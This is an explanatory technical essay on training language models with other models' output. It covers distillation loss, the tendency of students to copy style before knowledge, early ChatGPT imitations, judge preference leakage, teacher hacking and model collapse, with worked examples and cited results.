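# Style mimicry and data drift in language models trained on another model's text

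## Training a model on another model's text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, given everything before it. A base model, which has only been pretrained on general text, may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on prompts paired with example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People can write those answers, but other language models now write a large share of them.

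Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It often works well, and it is cheap because a teacher can answer hundreds of thousands of prompts without a paid annotator. But the student may pick up the teacher's phrasing, layout, biases and odd habits while missing the behaviour the developer wanted, and its writing may become less like human writing.

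Training a model on another model's text is now routine. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon fine-tuned a 106-billion-parameter model on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. Several of those datasets already contained answers from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mixtral, Kimi and GPT-OSS models. The team commissioned no new human answers and regenerated none of the existing ones, so the habits of about a dozen teacher models entered the training data largely unchanged. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained almost entirely on synthetic text, nearly 80 billion tokens generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

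### From prompts to a fine-tuned student

The usual pipeline has four steps: choose prompts, have the teacher answer them, filter the answers, and fine-tune the student on what remains. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on these steps for reasoning models. Their prompts came from human forums and contests, from models, and from mixtures of the two. To compare prompt sources, they had one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, write new answers to every question, even when the source supplied one. They fine-tuned the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 examples for each variant.

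They found that students trained on QwQ-32B's answers were stronger than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the target benchmarks. They also tried many methods for verifying and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement. Something in a teacher's text besides the correctness of the answers therefore affects the student.

Filters mostly check for things other than style. Chang and colleagues checked that each example had well-formed reasoning tags, a valid order of turns and an acceptable length, and they removed 4,187 examples that overlapped or nearly overlapped with benchmark questions. None of these checks measures tone or phrasing. They also masked the prompts and tool outputs, so that only the assistant's tokens, 27.0 billion out of 44.5 billion, counted in training.

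### The training loss

Write x for a prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and S for the probabilities that the student assigns. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the teacher's tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all N answer tokens in the dataset. A token adds nothing to the sum if the student assigned it probability 1, and 2.3 nats (units of log-probability under the natural logarithm) if the student assigned it probability 0.1. Training lowers L by raising the probability the student assigns to the tokens the teacher wrote.

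Now take the average over all the answers y that the teacher, T, might have given to the prompt. The expected loss for a whole answer splits into two parts:

E[−log S(y | x)] = E[−log T(y | x)] + E[log (T(y | x) / S(y | x))]

The first part is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the student. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, written KL(T‖S). It is never negative, and it is zero only when teacher and student give every answer the same probability. Training can change only the second part, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising this divergence. Dividing by N changes only the scale. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) states the same equivalence.

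Suppose a teacher opens 80% of its answers with "Certainly" and 20% with "Yes", while the student splits them evenly. The divergence at that first token is about 0.19 nats, and training removes it by moving the student to 80/20. The developer may have wanted neither word, but that preference cannot affect the result because the objective does not include the intended behaviour. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, call the teacher's answers a "proxy to a gold sequence" and note that the objective does not depend on what makes the proxy good.

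It helps to distinguish three distributions over answers: the intended behaviour, the teacher's behaviour and the student's behaviour. The intended behaviour usually exists only as an idea in the developer's head or as a written specification, and the teacher approximates it with errors and mannerisms of its own. Fine-tuning brings the student closer to the teacher, but the developer cares about how close the student is to the intended behaviour. A student that matched the teacher exactly would be as far from the intended behaviour as the teacher is. Training can even move the student further away from it. Tiapkin and colleagues give the simple case of a student that starts out closer to the intended behaviour than its teacher does. To look for the effect in more realistic conditions, they built an experiment with an artificial ground truth, which a later section covers.

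### Changes in the prompts and changes in the answers

A training set can shift because the prompts change, say from cooking to contract law, while the writer stays the same, or because a different writer answers the same prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, gives a clear example of a change of writer. The model's developers replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completions in existing examples with new ones from GPT-4.1.

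Here, "data drift" means the shift in the distribution of answers when model-written examples replace human-written ones, and the effect of that shift on the student's output. Engineers often use the term for a change in the inputs that a deployed system receives. Measuring drift in the answers properly requires a matched control student trained on human answers to the same prompts. Without that control, a change in topic can be mistaken for a change in style.

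A student trained on a teacher's answers learns to predict the fiftieth token of an answer from 49 tokens written by the teacher. In use, it must predict that token from 49 tokens of its own. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains the consequence, known as exposure bias: once the student's answer departs from the kind of text it trained on, the student makes every later prediction from a context that training may never have covered.

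Training text from any source other than the current student is off-policy data. In on-policy training, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each point in it. This requires repeated sampling and constant access to the teacher, which *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) identifies as the method's main drawback. It also requires the teacher's probabilities, which are unavailable to a developer who can see only the teacher's written answers. Off-policy training is less demanding and not always worse. In experiments on merging the skills of several teachers into one student, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned off-policy training recovered those skills about as well as on-policy training did. Both methods train the student towards the teacher's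 behaviour, but on-policy training corrects the student on text it wrote itself.

### Why style comes first

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which 190 are stylistic (greetings, connectives, list markers, hedges) and 10 carry facts. Fine-tuning improves the log-probability of each stylistic token by 0.5 nats and that of each factual token by 2.5 nats. Style then contributes 190 × 0.5 = 95 nats and the facts contribute 10 × 2.5 = 25, so style accounts for most of the 120 nats gained, even though each factual token improves five times as much as each stylistic one. A student model that learned only the style would achieve 79% of the available improvement. Early attempts to copy ChatGPT, which the next section covers, came close to learning only the style.

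The gain is less even in real answers. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) took answers from an assistant model and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token. On average over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of tokens were the base model's first choice. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and these were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "cannot", and words of thanks or apology. Rank is a coarse measure, since a token can stay in first place while its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8 nats. But *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured losses directly on long reasoning traces and found that about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 nats before any fine-tuning, which leaves them little to gain. In a more realistic version of the example,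 a few stylistic tokens would therefore improve a great deal and most of the rest would hardly change.

What the student learns first depends more on repetition than on the size of the total gain. The same connectives and headings recur in thousands of examples, so every training step pushes the student in the same direction, whereas a particular fact may appear once. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, used this difference to identify boilerplate in training data for models that use software tools. They randomly reassigned the answers in 1% of their training data to the wrong prompts and fine-tuned a model on the result. A stock phrase like "I should call" stays predictable after this shuffle, but the name of the right tool does not. They counted tokens that became easier to predict as boilerplate and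 the rest as reasoning. When they gave more weight to whichever group had the higher loss, in practice the reasoning tokens, LLaMA3-8B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 59.3. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had favored boilerplate at the expense of reasoning.

Style can transfer almost completely. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured how often models backtracked, or stopped to reconsider an earlier step. The student, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in 100% of its reasoning traces before training and in 12.6% after fine-tuning on traces from the teacher, Kimi K3, which backtracked in 10.6%. The style the student picked up may not be the teacher's usual one, since the researchers had asked the teacher for concise traces under fixed headings and had shown it the recorded answer.

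Distillation can transfer skill as well as style. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on model-written solutions to command-line tasks and raised its score on a standard test from 3.4% to 27.4%. By contrast, the "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects a format for expressing it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give it some support by measuring how short a program can be and still adapt a pretrained model to a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. They also report the critics' main objection, that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if only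 the format is changing. The safer conclusion is that a model picks up style early and with little training, and that a similar style is poor evidence that it has learned anything else.

### Many behaviours fit the same examples

A student with a very low loss may still not have learned what the developer intended. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that predict about equally well. Such models can differ sharply on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a teacher answers easy geography questions accurately and in a confident tone. A student that learned to state what it knows and a student that learned to sound certain would write identical answers to those questions. They would respond differently to a question neither knows the answer to, and no example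 in the data shows which of them is right.

*It's All Training* generated each question in its question-answering data from a passage that contained the answer. With no other examples, every question would have come with a confident reply, and the model would have learned always to answer. To prevent this, the paper made 20% of the examples end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

Students also change in ways that the teacher's profile does not predict. Shimabucoro and colleagues had models answer 52,000 neutral prompts and fine-tuned other models on the results. In some pairings, the student's answers more than doubled in length. After training on answers from the smaller LLaMa2-7B, LLaMa2-13B went from 7.71% to 13.88% on a measure of bias about disability, though none of the prompts targeted that subject. In other pairings, the student's social bias fell even though its teacher's was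 higher. The training text evidently did not determine these properties, which depended instead on some mixture of the student's earlier training and chance effects of fine-tuning.

### The classifier test

In several later cases, the question is how much two sources of text differ, such as a student model and its teacher, or a student model and humans. The common method is to train a classifier to tell the sources apart and test how often it succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on.

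Its success has an exact ceiling. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the two sources produce a text y. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all possible texts. It runs from 0, for identical sources, to 1, for sources that never produce the same text. If the two sources are equally frequent, the best possible rule assigns each text to whichever source is more likely to have produced it. That rule is correct with probability

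½ Σ max(P(y), Q(y)) = (1 + TV) / 2

because the larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference. No classifier can do better, so any accuracy that a classifier truly has implies TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, derive the same bound in terms of error rates and use it to audit synthetic data. An accuracy of 90% means a distance of at least 0.8.

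The accuracy must be measured on held-out texts, and it carries sampling error. With 1,000 independent test texts, an observed accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, which makes the bound on TV uncertain by about 0.04. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) constructs bounds that account for this sampling error. Accuracy also depends on the amount of text per decision, since ten answers from one source are easier to attribute than one. With more than two sources, accuracy no longer converts directly into a distance, and *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability* (2017) gives ranges instead.

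A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance between two sources. An accuracy of 52% may mean that the sources are nearly identical or that the classifier is weak. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that a learned detector can discard information that the ideal rule would use. High accuracy shows that the sources differ, but not how much the difference matters. If one model opened every answer with "Certainly" and another never did, the distance between them would be 1, and a classifier could reach 100% accuracy from the first word alone.

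## Early copies of ChatGPT: style without knowledge

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several groups had fine-tuned open models on its answers. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that AI companies would soon have no advantage left. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked such claims by training their own copies. The copies wrote much like ChatGPT, but on most tests of knowledge and skill they did no better than their base models.

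### Training and testing the copies

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the messaging service Discord. The requests included coding tasks and several languages.

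About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. They saw two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and either picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. GPT-4 made similar comparisons. The researchers also ran three standard benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions that people typed into Google) and HumanEval (small programming problems).

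The crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because this figure includes ties, it does not show that they preferred the copies. Workers who could not tell the two models apart would produce the same score if they called 40% of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly. It was still a strong result for a 13-billion-parameter model. But adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, and benchmark accuracy stayed flat or fell. A larger base model improved both.

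### What the copies learned

To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own answers to those prompts, which gave a rough ceiling on similarity.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA, no imitation | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
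|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 150 million tokens, the copy used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. Most of the other changes came within the first 20 million tokens. By then, tone had reached its ceiling and word overlap had risen by 21 points. Word overlap rose by only 2 more points over the next 130 million.

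One prompt was a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. REINFORCE adjusts the program's behaviour according to the total reward that followed it, which varies a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so makes the adjustments less noisy. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and had an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary beginning with "Overall". The copy's answer had the same three parts and the same confident tone, but its list wrongly included a separate critic for each action as a feature of REINFORCE. The standard algorithm has no critic, and the researchers judged the whole answer wrong.

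The copies also picked up some desirable habits. They produced less toxic text than their base models because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The later conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, gives these benefits more weight, concluding that imitation can help train models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but that adding imitation data does not close the gap in capability.

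### Broad and narrow imitation

Imitation did raise accuracy when the training data closely matched the test. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them, and asked it to write similar ones. This produced about 6,000 short factual questions with answers of a few words each.

Training on this small, narrow set raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 17 to 22, while training on the broad mixture lowered it to 10. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the narrow set raised the score from 20 to 27 and the broad mixture lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow set closed 36% of the gap for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one.

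The 6,000 questions in the narrow set can cover only a tiny part of the material in Natural Questions, so they probably taught the models few of the facts it tests. The benchmark also requires the model's answer to match the reference answer exactly. A model that has learned to reply with a name or a date will score better than one that has learned to reply with a friendly paragraph, even if both have the same knowledge. Some of the difference in scores between broad and narrow imitation is therefore probably due to format. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training data conflicted with the benchmarks. Training on short answers written by people would have helped to separate the effects of format and knowledge, but the study had no such control.

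Their broader explanation had two parts. First, a student improves on tasks that are common in its training data, so matching ChatGPT on everything would take a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus. Second, the student depends on the strength of its base model, because fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows. They also warned that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess.

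### Later successes with reasoning

Less than two years later, distillation produced large gains in mathematics. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its reasoning model, and used no reinforcement learning afterwards (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, the fine-tuned Qwen models scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. AIME answers are whole numbers that a program can check, so a confident style could not have produced these scores.

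Single runs on such a small contest are noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports more than 20 repeated tests of the 32-billion-parameter student, which scored from 60% to 80% on AIME 2024 and averaged about 70%. On AIME 2025, held after the model's release, it averaged about 56%. The gain was somewhat smaller on these new problems.

These results support the explanation's claim about base models. The smallest R1 student had about as many parameters as GPT-2 did in the 2023 study but started from a far better base, so size had only been a proxy for quality. The teacher's text mattered too. When DeepSeek-AI trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone, it reached 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model.

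The amount of data also made a difference. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares the R1 students, which were trained on a larger dataset, with Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K, a curated set of only 1,000 reasoning examples. On MATH, an easier benchmark than AIME, the s1K models scored 42.6% and the R1 students 81.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 32 billion the scores were 87.0% and 91.4%. On AIME, the R1 students scored far higher at every size. Some of the models compared started from different checkpoints, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that a strong base model needs much less data for easier tasks.

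The number of different problems turned out to matter less. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of problems while keeping the number of reasoning traces roughly constant. Students trained on 500 problems with 128 sampled solutions each did about as well as students trained on 16,000 problems with four each. Students trained only on traces with incorrect final answers still reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct ones, and kept 94.7% of the improvement over the base model.

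Training on mathematics also helped on other subjects. In one typical case, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 16.2% to 29.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Random guessing would give 25%, so the base model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish one.

The coverage explanation is better supported for facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested facts and skill separately with artificial lookup tables. Each table assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could not work out any entry from the others. The skill was to combine entries in branching calculations. After on-policy training, students averaged 79.1% on calculation structures they had never seen, against 0.7% for a control whose teacher lacked the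 skill. The students averaged 13.1% on the facts that only the teacher had learned.

Much of that difference came from the direction of the divergence. Tang and Yang used the reverse divergence, KL(S‖T), which weights each token by the student's own probability, so a correct answer adds little to the training signal if the student gives it almost no probability. When they switched to KL(T‖S), which ordinary fine-tuning minimises, the students learned many more of the facts. Students can learn facts from a teacher, but each random fact has to appear in the training data, whereas a skill can generalise from a limited set of examples.

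Even KL(T‖S) can favour reasoning when the teacher supplies full probabilities. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model and compared distillation with ordinary training on the same text. Distillation improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. By the end of pretraining, the student had already learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those the teacher was least confident about. For the second group, distillation pushed the student towards the correct answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

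### A stronger teacher and a weaker student

Training on a good teacher model's answers can also produce a disappointing student. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one student model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on three teachers' answers to the same kind of questions about long documents. They tested the students on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model must learn rules or facts from a document and apply them. GPT-5.1 checks each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. Before fine-tuning, the student scored 13.7%.

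| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning length | Student's reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher and had the weakest student, although the difference between 19.7% and 19.8% is only about two tasks and could easily be chance. More clearly, Kimi-K3's six-point lead over GLM-5.2 disappeared in their students. All three students had about the same median reasoning length, in tokens, as their teachers. Kimi-K3 could do well with fairly short reasoning, and its student learned to keep its reasoning short without learning to solve as many tasks with it.

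In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour helping to install a doorbell and to brush off any personal questions. The user had lost a screw and asked whether the neighbour had one at home. Both teachers passed, but only one of their students did. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, treated the question as purely practical and broke the rule. Qwen3.8-2.4T's student spent 408 tokens going through the rules one at a time, considered whether the question was personal, and followed the rule.

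A separate experiment in the same work also suggests that this student needs to reason at length. After further reinforcement learning, it scored 24.6% with a median of 10,481 reasoning tokens. With a penalty on length, it used 4,012 tokens and scored 20.9%, close to Kimi-K3's student in both length and score. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a similar case with two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, one of which had extra training to be concise. Learning from the concise teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%.

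Length cannot be the whole explanation. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for command-line agents, where training on a teacher's shortest successful attempts produced better students than training on its longest. Sharing a model family may also help, since the best teacher on CL-bench was a Qwen model teaching another Qwen model. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers from distant model families often gave worse results. It also found, as Guha and colleagues did, that QwQ-32B was often a better teacher than much larger models. Stronger teachers do sometimes help. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), which used on-policy training, a stronger teacher raised a student's score on mathematical proofs by 0.9 points more than a weaker one did.

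A student can also copy a teacher's typical length without learning when to reason for longer. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 but averaged 0.34 for its six distilled students, below the 0.53 for instruction-tuned models of the same types and sizes. The students were still more accurate than those models, at 90.0% against 85.7%.

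The old weakness in factual knowledge also remained. The best CL-bench student improved from 47.4% to 63.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, but fell from 20.9% to 18.7% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Wu and colleagues had not tried to teach the student general knowledge.

### Why raters and model judges missed the gap

The crowd workers in 2023 judged overall quality, and few could have known, for example, whether the REINFORCE algorithm uses a critic. Gudibande and colleagues had already removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. On the remaining prompts, a worker without expert knowledge could quickly see that an answer was fluent and well organised, but would have needed time and effort to check whether it was true. The researchers recommended expert raters and harder prompts.

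GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. But GPT-4 was hardly an independent check, because it comes from the same company as ChatGPT, whose text the copies had learned from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model judge favours student models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then acted as judges and compared the students' answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Write W(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and Aᵢ for the average of the win rates that judges i and j give to that student. The preference leakage score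 for the pair is

½ [(W(i, i) − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (W(j, j) − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ]

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. The score measures only disagreement between judges, so GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased. Two judges that favored the same irrelevant features to the same degree would score zero.

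The bias was weaker when the judge was a different model from the teacher. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging students of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with judges from older series. It was also lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers instead of from the teachers' own text.

Style accounts for part of the bias. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove particular features while keeping the meaning. For GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, to 9.8% without the formatting and to 11.2% without the wording. The judges did not seem to recognise their students, since they performed close to chance or below it when asked to identify them. The answers did contain distinguishing features, because a small trained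 classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

Correcting the bias is harder than detecting it. Li and colleagues found that, on comparisons people had already labelled, GPT-4 wrongly favoured student models related to it 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Telling GPT-4 about the problem or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

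Objective tests avoid these preferences, but they miss errors in anything they don't score. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation made a Qwen3-8B student more accurate on medical exam questions, but its written reasoning contained more errors. A benchmark that scored only the final answers would have shown a clear improvement.

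## A teacher's errors, copied and compounded

The students in the previous section often failed to match their teachers. However, a student that matches its teacher closely also copies the teacher's errors. Developers rarely see this happen, because they can measure a student's distance from its teacher but not its distance from the intended behaviour. Tiapkin and colleagues were able to measure both in the laboratory by using a third model, the oracle, to define the right answers.

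### The oracle experiment

The researchers took prompts from real datasets, had the oracle answer them, and trained a teacher on the oracle's answers. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers. Write O, T and S for the probabilities that the oracle, teacher and student assign to an answer. The researchers tracked two distances on held-out prompts:

- KL(T‖S), from teacher to student, which training tries to reduce
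- KL(O‖S), from oracle to student, which a real developer would care about but could not measure

They defined teacher hacking as training that lowers the distance to the teacher while raising the distance to the oracle.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose each model answers a question with a number drawn from a bell curve of variance 1. The oracle's curve is centred on 0, the teacher's on 1 and the untrained student's on −2. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared difference between their centres. As training moves the student's centre from −2 to 1, its divergence from the teacher falls steadily from 4.5 to 0. Its divergence from the oracle falls from 2 to 0 as its centre reaches 0, then rises to 0.5 as the student learns only the teacher's error.

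The experiment used T5, an older family of Google models. In the main runs, T5-large taught T5-base to summarise news articles, translate English into German, or follow written instructions. Each student made 50 passes, or epochs, over a dataset of 200,000 to 500,000 examples. It learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities at every position. Training this way has the same expected loss as fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

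Teacher hacking appeared in all three tasks when the teacher answered each prompt once and the student reused those answers in every epoch. In summarisation, the student's plotted distance to the teacher kept falling, from about 18 to 7 nats per answer, while its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose, staying between about 17 and 21. Even the best students were therefore much further from the oracle than from the teacher. The pattern also appeared with two other training losses, the reverse KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

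Ordinary overfitting is different because a student that has only memorised its training answers moves away from the teacher on new prompts. The researchers saw this when T5-large taught the much smaller T5-small, and they classed it as overfitting. When T5-base taught T5-small, the distance to the teacher levelled off while the distance to the oracle rose. They called this teacher hacking, although their formal definition requires the distance to the teacher to fall.

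### Fixed answers and fresh answers

The researchers then repeated the training with the same prompts but new answers for every batch. The teacher wrote the answers in some runs, and the student wrote them in others, as in on-policy training. Either way, the student kept moving closer to both the teacher and the oracle, so the problem came from reusing the answers.

A likely explanation is that each answer combines patterns the teacher shares with the oracle, the teacher's habitual errors, and chance details of that sample. Early in training, the student learns patterns that recur across many prompts, including most of what the teacher got right. By the thirtieth pass, little of this is left to learn, and the student can lower its training loss mainly by fitting the details of those particular answers. If the teacher writes new answers each time, the chance details vary and only recurring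 patterns accumulate. Consistent with this, training loss fell faster on fixed answers, but the students trained on them ended up further from both the teacher and the oracle.

The variety of the prompts mattered too. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the total number of answers constant but used either all the prompts with one answer each, half of them with two, or a fifth of them with five. In summarisation, the training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but students trained on fewer prompts ended up further from the oracle. The same effect appeared in instruction following but not in translation, perhaps because the short sentences used for translation offered little variety.

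This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Yu and colleagues that the number of different mathematics problems mattered little. They measured accuracy, and a student can keep giving correct final answers while the way it writes them drifts away from the target.

Several cheaper measures also helped:

- Two or three answers per prompt, written in advance, brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle.
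- When the student wrote new answers for 10% of the training data, its distance to the oracle stopped rising.
- With 50% new answers, teacher hacking disappeared.
- Stopping after one to three epochs avoided the problem.

Fresh answers prevent the harm from reusing a limited sample, but they do not correct the teacher's errors. In the toy example, unlimited fresh answers would bring the student's centre to 1, where the teacher is, not back to 0. On-policy distillation can therefore still pass on a teacher's disposition, as a later section on Gemini describes.

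### A warning sign in the learning curve

A developer without an oracle may still be able to detect teacher hacking. With fresh answers, the distance to the teacher followed a power law, d = C·k^(−a), where k is the number of epochs and C and a are constants. This is a straight line on a log-log plot. With fixed answers, the curve bent away from the line when teacher hacking began.

Suppose the distance falls from 16 after one epoch to 12 after three. Under a power law, it falls by a quarter each time the training time triples, so it should be 9 after nine epochs and 6.75 after 27. A developer who measured 8.5 after 27 epochs would have reason to stop and collect new answers.

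Ordinary overfitting also bends the curve, so a bend alone does not show which problem has occurred. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities. A developer who has only the teacher's text can measure the loss on held-out answers, but that loss includes the teacher's entropy, an unknown constant that bends the line of a power law by itself. It is unclear how well the pattern holds for today's much larger models.

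### When each student teaches the next

The oracle experiment had only one student. If each student generates the training data for the next, errors can build up over the generations. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

The simplest example again uses a bell curve. Start with a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Draw n samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw n samples from the new distribution, and repeat. If x̄ is the average of the samples, the fitted variance is

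σ₁² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The sum can be rewritten as

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ₀)² − n(x̄ − μ₀)²

On the right, the first term has an expected value of nσ₀². The second has an expected value of σ₀², because the variance of an average of n samples is σ₀²/n. Subtracting and dividing by n gives

E[σ₁²] = (1 − 1/n) σ₀²

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average because the samples' total squared distance from the sample mean x̄ is always smaller than from the true mean. Every generation repeats the error, so after t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀². With n = 100 samples per generation, the expected variance halves after ln 2 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 69 generations. With n = 1,000, it halves after about 693.

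The variance in a typical run shrinks faster than the average variance across runs, because a few runs in which the variance happens to stay high pull up the average. With n = 100, the median variance halves in about 34 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays at σ₀² in every generation. But the variance in a single run still shrinks towards zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink a number. For instance, a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75% of the original.

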